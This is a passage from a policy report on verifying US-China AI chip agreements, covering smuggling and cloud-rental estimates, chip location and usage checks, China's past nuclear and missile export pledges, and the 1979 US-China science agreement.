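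The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for up to 96 hours. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and plastics makers now use in huge amounts. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 plant and may stay for up to 24 hours. The same rules apply to many factories that make unlisted organic chemicals.

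Vaynman and Volpe note that companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. One limit caps the inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 plants and factories that make unlisted chemicals. The cap is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 such sites could therefore have at most 2% of them inspected each year. If inspectors chose 20 at random each year, any given factory would have an 18% chance of at least one visit in ten years.

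Another protection is built into the inspectors' chemical analyser, which can run in a mode that compares a sample only with a library of relevant chemicals. It reports whether one of these is present and ignores the sample's other contents. Inspectors therefore learn only the answer to one agreed question, as they did with the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. Nobody has an equivalent for computing. Inspectors can identify phosgene from a small sample, but no small sample of a chip's activity reliably shows what the whole job is for.

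Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No member has ever used this right. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad, so Washington could hardly call similar Chinese limits unreasonable. Relying on declared sites is risky. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, yet UN-backed investigators found that it used sarin in 2017.

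Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate as one remedy, provided that both sides trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq shows why a government might doubt that an inspectorate would keep its secrets.

### What outsiders can estimate without inspectors

The United States already tries, without Chinese help, to find out how much American computing power reaches China. Researchers measure this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Their estimates are a fair test of how much can be learned by observing from outside.

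*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It is then lowered to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in smuggled chips by the number of chips each sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers.

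The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 2 million, and a rate of 80% would imply 250,000. Epoch AI based its median partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is reasonable without better data, but the median is still a guess, since chip smuggling may be detected at a different rate.

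Customs data offer a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the goods, because China does not ban the sale of chips under US export controls. But customs records often differ for innocent reasons. If a server travels from Malaysia to China through a third country, Malaysia may record that country as the destination while China records Malaysia as the source.

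In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade and company data to trace some of the restricted chips to universities. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give a high figure in *No Red Flags*, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the supporting equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so that much power would run just over a million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so including them would raise the total in H100 equivalents.

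Rented computing power is even harder to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud companies own, subtracts what American AI developers rent, and estimates how much of the rest Chinese customers could be using. The upper figure is the most they could rent, not a forecast. As far as the paper's author knows, cloud companies do not report the true number to the US government.

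The Institute for Progress (IFP) published the most detailed forecast in October 2026. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the forecast covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access. IFP expects China's total computing power to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. Rented computing power would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, accounting for over two-fifths of the increase. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that IFP estimates that 24% of Chinese AI computing power comes from rented foreign data centres and 22% from smuggled chips.

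IFP used these figures to argue for tighter controls, but Washington's November rule on remote access has since made the forecast for renting out of date. According to 정, Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to foreign data centres. DeepSeek began limiting its non-paying users in November to save computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*), though the rule may not be the cause.

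Analysts have also tried to check the national total by estimating demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips and foreign cloud access and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In a second ChinaTalk article, another analyst estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their known work and got 2.8 million. The second figure is weaker confirmation than the close match suggests, because its method involves more guesswork, by its author's admission, and it was published a day after the first.

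The top of the range for smuggling is more than five times the bottom, and for renting it is 13 times. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, monitoring from outside is not good enough to support a limit on China's total computing power, so an agreement with such a limit would need China's cooperation.

### Four checks on chips

Researchers and officials have proposed four main ways to check chips with the help of their makers or owners.

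| Check | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Customers, prices and order sizes | Companies keep them, but no one combines them |
| On-site counts | Whether the chips are in the building that day | The site's layout and the size of its stock | In use, with few inspectors |
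| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Rough location, through a network connection | Early software, which customers can decline |
| Records of data-centre use | Who used how much computing power, and perhaps for what | Customers, business volume and possibly model designs | Billing records exist; tamper-proof measurement does not |

**Production and sales records** are the easiest place to start, because so few companies make advanced chips, but they become unreliable after the first sale. Customers billed in Singapore provide about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but over 99% of that hardware goes elsewhere, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. An inspector with only the invoices would look for the chips in the wrong country. American records also don't cover Huawei's chips, so a limit on China's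 total would require Huawei's production figures, which Beijing has good reason to keep secret.

**On-site counts** can test the records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's staff found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and they could have been in storage or in transit.

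Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If 37% of the chips on a list are missing, as the Megaspeed figures suggest, an inspector who picks ten serial numbers at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, a 95% chance takes about 300 picks. The operator must produce each chip quickly, or it could borrow chips from another site. It could also move the chips after the inspection. In one alleged smuggling case, a $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still lists its 2,400 chips as diverted. The US government had eight export control officers abroad in 2025. It plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later if Congress funds them, according to 정.

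**Signal delay** can check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has made the journey in both directions, so the chip is at most

200 × t / 2 km

away. A reply in 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that fast is not in China. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could in theory answer from 1,500 km away, which is still not far enough.

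Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so a chip always seems farther away than it is. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may just be due to a busy network. The method is weaker close to a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need to receive the chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China.

The check locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself. A smuggler who extracts the key can leave it on a computer in Malaysia and take the chip to China. An owner can also disconnect the chip, in which case the seller learns only that it has stopped responding. CNAS (2026) recommends location verification against smuggling, and bills in Congress would require it. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location verification software that customers could choose to install. China's internet regulator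 cited American calls for tracking features when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. Its suspicion is understandable, since a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip reporting its location to an American company reports nothing else.

Location checks do not show who is renting the chips. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of training a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A delay check would have confirmed only that those chips were where they were supposed to be.

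**Records of data-centre use** are meant to fill that gap. The simplest list each customer and its chip-hours (the number of chips it used times the hours it used them). The November rule depends on such information because a data centre must know whether its Chinese-owned customers together exceed 12 million TPP. A customer can get round this by using a shell company or dividing its work among several providers.

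Small errors in the records matter more at large sites. A data centre with 10,000 chips has about 7.2 million chip-hours a month. An operator that could hide 5% of them would need nearly eight months to hide the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3. With 100,000 chips, an operator hiding the same share would need a little over three weeks.

Working out what a computing job is for is harder than measuring its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies classifying chip activity as a core difficulty when the operator is trying to deceive the inspector. This becomes harder when training is spread over many sites and when better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs. The paper still considers many agreements verifiable, even on short notice, given strong political will and some participation by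 the monitored countries, but it says the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research first.

Brundage (2025) is similarly hopeful about the long run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. The layers overlap deliberately. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. This gain disappears if a single trick defeats every check, such as a government keeping a secret data centre where none of them apply. Whistleblower protection may be the least dependable layer in China, where an engineer who reports a violation to foreigners risks prison.

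Chip design could also make it easier to check how chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests chips that can only run finished models, or only do other selected kinds of work. A seller of such chips would not have to watch for forbidden training, though it still could not tell whether a buyer was using a finished model for commercial or military purposes.

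For now, a rented chip outside China is much easier to check than one sold to China. American officials can visit a data centre in Malaysia with the Malaysian government's permission, and the operator knows who pays and can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Once an H200 is in Shenzhen, a visit needs MOFCOM's consent and nobody can take the chip back. American policy in 2026 nevertheless loosened the rules on sales and tightened those on renting. One argument for this is that Chinese companies were renting chips newer than the H200 for their most demanding training. But if Washington wants conditions it can enforce, licensed renting with good records is a better starting point than sales.

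## How China took on nonproliferation export rules

Between the early 1980s and 2004, China joined the main nuclear treaty, promised to follow a missile regime that still excludes it, and put both sets of commitments into Chinese law. It had once viewed the international rules against spreading nuclear weapons and missiles much as it now views U.S. chip controls, which it had no part in writing and regards as an abuse. This is the closest China has come to adopting a technology norm it did not write.

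### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five countries that tested a bomb before 1967, including China, may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and know-how for it.

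China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for over two decades, calling it discriminatory. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a doctoral thesis on American efforts to change China's policies, reports that in the early 1980s China exported nuclear equipment without safeguards to Latin America, Africa and South Asia. The most serious case was Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, said that in 1982 China supplied 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the design of a weapon it had already tested. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) reports that China received centrifuge technology in return.

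China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. The treaty allowed China to keep its nuclear weapons, so its main new obligation was to require safeguards on its nuclear exports. The treaty doesn't specify how members should run an export licensing system, and the United States spent the rest of the decade pressing China to create one.

The two countries also disagreed about Article IV. China argued that it could lawfully sell reactors to Iran because Iran belonged to the treaty and the IAEA had at that time found no violation. Washington replied that almost any nuclear help would benefit a secret weapons programme. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* describes how China gave way in stages. It cancelled a research reactor in 1992 and two power reactors in 1995, though it called the second decision a suspension.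 In October 1997 it dropped a plant that would have made uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It also promised no new nuclear projects in Iran, which helped to revive the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement.

China thus gave up sales that the treaty allowed. Later discoveries supported some of the American suspicions. In 2003 the IAEA learned that China had sent Iran 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, and Iran's first enrichment work used uranium gas from China.

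### Missile sales and missile pledges

Missiles had no equivalent to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1987 the Group of Seven industrial countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members agree on which exports to control and apply those controls through their own laws. The strictest category covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and factories. Members are expected to refuse almost all sales of these items. A second category covers components and materials listed in a technical annex, which members may sell after reviewing the risk. The MTCR has no counterpart to Article IV of the NPT, which supports access to peaceful nuclear technology, so it offers countries nothing in return for giving up missiles.

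China's arms makers needed export sales because the government had cut military orders in the 1980s. Three research institutes designed short-range missiles specifically to earn foreign currency and named them the M series, after the English word "missile". In 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia about 35 of its much larger DF-3 missiles. According to one account that Gill and Medeiros cite, one department of the Foreign Ministry had a draft of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) guidelines but did not know that another department was negotiating the Saudi sale.

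The United States imposed its first penalty in October 1987, when it stopped easing its technology controls on China because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. It resumed easing them in March 1988, after China privately promised to end the sales. Later pledges followed the same pattern. The table, based mainly on Kan, lists them with what the United States offered or threatened.

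| Date | China's pledge | The American side | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | To follow the MTCR's guidelines and parameters | Lifted sanctions of June 1991 on two state companies | China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan that November |
| October 1994 | To export no ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Lifted sanctions of August 1993 on China's aerospace ministry and related companies | Chinese companies went on selling parts and production equipment |
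| May 1996 | To give no help to nuclear facilities without safeguards | Had threatened sanctions over magnets for Pakistan's enrichment plant, then imposed none | The Clinton administration said China complied; later intelligence reports were less sure |
| October 1997 | To start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Held a summit and activated the 1985 nuclear agreement | From 2001, US intelligence no longer reported that the pledge appeared to be holding |
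| November 2000 | To help no country build missiles that can carry nuclear weapons, and to publish a control list | Waived sanctions for past sales to Pakistan and Iran; resumed satellite licensing | New US sanctions in September 2001 |
| August 2002 | Published missile export regulations and the control list | Kept the 2001 sanctions; a presidential summit was two months away | More sanctions on Chinese companies from 2003 |

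Much of the trouble came from how China described the M-11's range. It put the range at just under 300 km, but that was with a payload of about 800 kg, and the missile flies farther with a lighter load. In a joint statement with the United States, China agreed that the limit applied to a missile's "inherent" capability, so a seller could no longer escape it by advertising a heavier warhead (Christopher and Qian, 1994, *The U.S. and China*). Secretary of State Warren Christopher called the result a "global and verifiable" ban, though the statement provided no way to verify it.

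Foreign Minister Qian Qichen said at the signing that China had made its pledge in 1992 after the United States lifted sanctions, and was reaffirming it on the same basis. When Washington imposed the 1993 sanctions, China had said it would reconsider the pledge, according to PTI, an Indian news agency. American officials saw sanctions as a way to enforce the pledge, while Beijing saw the pledge as applying only while there were no sanctions.

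The 1994 statement also did not mention the annex. Chinese companies sold Iran gyroscopes, accelerometers and machine tools. Gill and Medeiros consider these sales a use of loopholes that did not technically violate China's commitments. China said that much of this help was for the M-7, whose 180 km range was below the threshold, but Iran could use the same equipment for longer-range missiles. Washington was inconsistent about what China had accepted. A 1996 State Department fact sheet included the annex, but by 2000 the department had reportedly told Congress that China had agreed only to the guidelines.

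In a statement on 21 November 2000, China tried to close this gap without naming the regime. It promised to include dual-use goods in a licensing list and to apply "special scrutiny and caution" to unlisted goods bound for countries developing nuclear-capable missiles, according to the text in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000). Less than an hour later, the State Department announced what China would get in exchange. As with today's truce, the two governments signed no joint text and each announced its own part.

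*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) gives two likely reasons for the timing of the pledge. Congress had just granted China permanent normal trade relations, which an American official thought Beijing wanted to acknowledge. Some senators were also pushing a bill that would have required sanctions on Chinese companies that exported missiles.

The deal broke down over contracts signed before November 2000, which China considered exempt. In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent a dozen shipments of parts to Pakistan's missile programme, and that September the United States sanctioned the company and again stopped licensing satellites. Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks* reported that the Bush administration wanted China to resolve the old contracts and adopt formal missile controls before satellite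 licensing could resume. China published the regulations in August 2002, as a senior American official arrived to prepare for President Jiang Zemin's visit to Texas. Their control list follows the MTCR's, but they lack its strong presumption against selling complete missiles.

### The group that admitted China and the one that did not

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a stricter rule than the NPT. To import a reactor, a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status must accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, not just the reactor. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty and makes bombs at uninspected plants, cannot meet that condition.

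China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in January 2004. On 5 May it signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma, and on 28 May the group admitted it. The group's rule against such sales did not cover contracts a country had signed before joining. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state who defended China's membership in Congress, conceded that the administration had not seen the contract.

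In 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma. American officials said China would need an exemption from the NSG and that the United States would vote against one. China said the reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, and went ahead. By 2013 it had reportedly promised two more at Karachi, with a loan of $6.5 billion. All four have since started operating. The reactors have IAEA safeguards, so China can say it is complying with the NPT, but it has stretched the exception for old contracts. The American objection was also awkward, because in 2008 the group had exempted India, another nuclear power outside the treaty, at the United States' urging.

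China also applied to the MTCR in 2004, and the regime has never admitted it. Any member can block an applicant, and the members have not published their reasons. American critics had argued that membership would protect China from some US sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it obstruct decisions. In a 2009 cable quoted in The Washington Times' *China Missile Sales* (2011), the State Department still complained of a "lack of political will" in Beijing to stop missile transfers.

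Admitting China to export control regimes and excluding it both had drawbacks. As some in Congress had warned, Washington could no longer offer membership as a reward once China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China is outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, so it has to follow rules that it cannot help change.

### Why China changed

American pressure and inducements explain the timing of China's commitments well. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros's later book, American diplomacy played a significant and lasting role in China's change. In the thesis, Medeiros finds that all of China's missile pledges came out of talks with Washington, often under explicit pressure, and that China would probably not have made them otherwise. On nuclear exports, the United States mostly sped up changes already under way. However, the missile pledges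 are also the ones China has kept least well, which complicates the case for pressure.

Medeiros argues that Beijing came to see its missile pledges as political favours that depended on good relations, and especially on American restraint in selling arms to Taiwan. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and two months later China delivered the M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Kan thinks China had probably planned that delivery earlier. But ten years later a Chinese official was still calling arms sales to Taiwan "also a kind of proliferation".

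It is harder to tell which inducements mattered, because the two governments usually reached deals before summits, when both wanted good relations anyway. For example, Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders had made the 1997 promise on Iran mainly to improve relations with Washington. China's nuclear industry had not pushed hard for the American nuclear agreement, because it could already buy reactor technology from France, Russia and Canada.

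Penalties on individual companies had mixed results. About half of the Chinese entities that the George W. Bush administration sanctioned were sanctioned more than once. By 2006 some of them, including the state arms maker NORINCO, were seeking American training in export compliance. Kan takes this as proof that the sanctions had hurt their business. Yet in 2011 NORINCO and two other Chinese companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite United Nations sanctions.

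The clearest failure is the case of the trader Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee. Between 2004 and 2014 Washington sanctioned him or his companies 14 times over missile sales to Iran, and finally offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. China did not arrest him, though foreign reporters were able to reach him. US intelligence said that most suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme in 2011 were private, which might suggest weak enforcement more than government policy. But the Chinese government knew about Li and chose to leave him in business. The United States was still sanctioning Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme in 2024.

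Concern for reputation better explains China's acceptance of rules that nearly every country has accepted. China joined the NPT while it was trying to repair its image after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The strongest evidence comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grant aid, and people were protesting outside Chinese embassies in Central Asia. Chinese weapons scientists said they were "not technically ready" to stop. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry.

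China signed that September, though it has not ratified the treaty. It accepted a limit on its own arsenal, a greater sacrifice than giving up a few missile sales, and in its announcement it acknowledged the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros note, however, that before signing, China carried out six tests in 25 months, more than twice its usual pace, and that its new warheads may already have been further along than outsiders thought. They add that Japan's aid cut was also a form of economic pressure, so the case doesn't completely isolate the effect of reputation.

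Chinese expertise grew too late to explain the first pledges. The Foreign Ministry created its arms control department only in 1997, five years after China joined the NPT. Expertise does help explain how China turned general promises into detailed rules, such as the nuclear export regulations of 1997 and 1998. Medeiros credits contacts with American specialists for some of the growth in expertise, and argues that Chinese experts made the rules more acceptable at home by linking them to China's own security. But other reforms made enforcement harder. In 1998 the government abolished several bodies that had handled export licences, while trade liberalisation had created thousands of small exporters, many of which had probably never heard of the rules.

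Comparing nuclear and missile exports is the best way to weigh these explanations, because the same two governments bargained over both in the same years. The United States applied pressure on both, and the new arms control department dealt with both, so neither factor easily explains why China changed much more on nuclear exports. Medeiros concludes that acceptance of the norm mattered most, followed by foreign policy priorities and then administrative capacity.

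That ranking is plausible, but China may have accepted the nuclear norm more readily because the terms were more favorable. The NPT had almost universal membership and gave China a privileged position. The missile regime was a group of supplier countries that had not consulted China. It restricted a weapon that China exported but left out manned aircraft, such as the F-16s for Taiwan. China's aerospace companies also had more to lose, and missile sales supported its ties with Pakistan and Iran.

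### From selling missiles to buying chips

A chip agreement would face many of the same drafting problems. Negotiators would have to state whether it covers components, existing contracts and products just below a threshold. They would also have to settle whether China's promises remain in force if Washington imposes new sanctions, which the two sides never agreed on in the 1990s. In 1994 and 2000 the United States removed penalties in return for promises about the future, and found out only later whether Chinese companies would keep them. Suspensions with an end date, like those in the truce, carry less of this risk.

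China's current licensing system also grew out of these pledges. The 2024 regulation under which MOFCOM licenses rare earths replaced the 2002 missile rules and similar rules for dual-use nuclear and biological goods. American officials had urged China for years to control its exports effectively, and China now has that ability and also uses it against the United States.

The comparison between missiles and chips is much weaker on what China would have to give up. China promised to forgo some missile sales, and it could keep that promise by refusing licences to its own companies. Its aerospace industry lost money, but the rest of the economy was hardly affected. A limit on chips would be set by China's main rival and would restrict what China's whole computing industry could buy. China would also have to help enforce the limit, for example by stopping smuggled chips at its own ports. Nothing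 in the missile record suggests that Beijing would agree to this.

The United States also followed the missile guidelines it asked China to adopt, but it does not propose to limit its own purchases of chips. Washington also has less leverage than it did. Even in 2002, Medeiros thought that nonproliferation sanctions imposed very limited economic costs on China, and China can now retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

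The NPT allowed China and four other countries to keep nuclear weapons. As a buyer of chips, however, China is in a position closer to Iran's in the 1990s, because it says its purposes are civilian and the leading supplier does not believe it. A version of the NPT's Article IV for chips would offer China a steady supply for civilian use in return for inspections. But Beijing knows that such a general right may be worth little, because it backed out of reactor sales to Iran that Article IV allowed. It would have good reason to insist on fixed quantities and delivery dates.

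The missile precedent would apply more directly to rules on China's own exports of AI chips. If the two governments ever tried to agree on which countries should not receive such chips, China would again be deciding which of its sales to give up. When asked in 2000 why China did not join the missile regime, Zhang Yuanyuan, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said there was no rush and pointed out that other countries had drawn it up without China.

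## Agreements on scientific research

China helped write the rules for its scientific exchange with the United States, whereas other countries had written the nuclear and missile rules it promised to follow. President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries opened diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments, and it is still in force.

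### What a science agreement does

The 1979 agreement names seven fields, from agriculture to space, and leaves research subjects, costs and intellectual property to separate accords (text reproduced in USC U.S.-China Institute, *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*). A joint commission plans the work and is supposed to meet about once a year. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy runs the American side, and China's science ministry the Chinese side. By 2024, American and Chinese agencies had made about 30 protocols and 40 smaller agreements under the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024).

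The agreement has little money of its own, so agencies pay for projects from their own budgets. The U.S. Department of State's *Implementation of Agreement between the United States and China* (2016) gives the cost of administering the agreement as fractions of staff salaries. The main exception was a clean energy research centre, to which the two countries together committed $150 million.

The agreements give scientists official backing for their requests. An American who needs a visa, a virus sample or access to an earthquake zone can cite a document that both governments signed. Some of the resulting work could not have been done elsewhere. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health researchers followed nearly 250,000 pregnancies in China to test whether folic acid pills prevent spina bifida and similar defects. In the northern region, where such defects were common, the rate was 1.0 per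 1,000 among women who started taking the pills before conception and 4.8 per 1,000 among those who took none.

Ownership of results caused more trouble. The agreement promised equitable sharing, but a Chinese regulation on imported technology gave ownership of any improvement to whoever made it, which favoured the Chinese side when the work took place in China. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a post on a blog about Chinese intellectual property law, explains that the regulation outranked the agreement because China's cabinet had issued the regulation, while only a ministry had negotiated the agreement. New terms in 2018 let visiting researchers negotiate their share. China changed the regulation in 2019, after the United States filed a case at the World Trade Organization.

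### Renewals, lapses and the 2024 protocol

For decades the two governments renewed the agreement about every five years without much debate. They let it lapse on 26 October 2017, then revived it three months later, retroactively from 27 October, through a protocol included in the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018). They fully renewed the agreement in 2018.

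By 2023 many Republicans in Congress wanted to end the agreement. The Biden administration extended it for six months that August and for another six in February 2024, while it negotiated new terms. The agreement lapsed again on 27 August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a protocol extending it for five years from the date of the lapse, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). American officials told Reuters that work under the agreement had continued in the meantime (Martina and Brunnstrom, 2024, *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China*).

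| Subject | 1979 text | December 2024 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Seven named fields, plus any others both sides choose | Basic research only, without critical and emerging technologies |
| Participants | Government agencies, universities and other bodies | Government agencies |
| Access and safety | Best efforts to ease travel and give access to places and data | The same promise, and a new clause against arbitrary detention and exit bans |
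| Data | Results may go to scientists worldwide unless an accord says otherwise | An annex on sharing data and on reciprocity |
| Disputes | No procedure | A procedure for disputes the agencies cannot settle |
| Leaving | No early exit; ends after five years unless extended | Runs to August 2029; allows termination if dispute resolution fails |

ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* reports that the excluded technologies include AI and quantum computing. The United States asked for the main changes. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy, treats the promise of prompt entry and exit as part of the new protection for scientists, but the same sentence is in Article 7 of the 1979 text. The clause on detention and exit bans is new, but its wording is weaker than that of the travel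 promise, since governments "shall" ease travel but only "should" not detain researchers arbitrarily.

Experts also disagree about how much the protocol requires. Simon and Wagner (2025) read it as guaranteeing American researchers access in proportion to what Chinese researchers receive, and they call its dispute procedure binding. They wrote their paper, *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy. Seligsohn and Kennedy describe the data annex as a mechanism that agencies may choose to use. Their reading is more convincing, because nothing in the protocol obliges either government to start a project, and the final remedy in a dispute seems to be termination rather than a ruling.

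### Little visible activity

The agreement has produced almost no visible results since its renewal. Each American proposal needs a State Department review of risks and benefits, but by April 2025 the press was reporting that the department would close the office responsible for science agreements. In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) published an upbeat survey of scientific exchange that described Yale students discussing AI in Beijing and a seminar for science teachers in Fujian, but named no project under the agreement. The joint science commission of Britain and China met in Beijing in November 2025, according to the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025). The United States and China do not appear to have announced an equivalent meeting.

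The agreement was also missing from the results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists new talks on AI risk and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but nothing on joint research.

Agencies may still be exchanging earthquake readings and flu samples. Outsiders can't easily tell, because in 2016 Congress repealed the requirement to report on the agreement every two years. The last report listed work by a dozen agencies, including a three-month stay by nuclear inspectors at a Chinese reactor site and summer research in China by 40 American graduate students.

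### The Soviet precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement at President Nixon's Moscow summit in May 1972. By 1974 they had 11 agreements covering separate fields, including space, health, energy and the environment. The best-known result was the docking of an American and a Soviet spacecraft in 1975. In another project, Soviet researchers had a large test plant for generating electricity from hot ionised gas but lacked a magnet as good as the Americans'. American engineers flew a superconducting magnet weighing about 40 tons to Moscow in 1977.

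Critics said the Soviet Union gained more, since it lagged in most fields and badly in computing. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson examined the security risks in 1982. It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology with military uses, but that very little of it came through universities and open scientific contact. Far more came through espionage and through legal and illegal trade.

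Scientific exchanges between the United States and the Soviet Union depended on political relations. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter cancelled high-level meetings and sharply cut activity but left the agreements in force. President Reagan let the agreements on space, energy and general science expire in 1982, after the Polish government imposed martial law. Work on health and the environment continued at a lower level, and in January 1989 the American and Soviet governments signed a new agreement limited to basic science.

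The United States and the Soviet Union had a separate agreement for each field, which made it possible to cut some and keep others. The United States and China put every field under one umbrella agreement, so in 2023 a dispute about sensitive technology also endangered cooperation on influenza. The 2024 protocol reduces that risk by removing the sensitive fields. But official exchanges made up a much larger part of Soviet-American contact than of Chinese-American contact, because Moscow decided who could travel. Most Chinese scientists in America came through ordinary university admissions and hiring. About 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, and no science agreement controls what they learn.

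### Open research and controlled work

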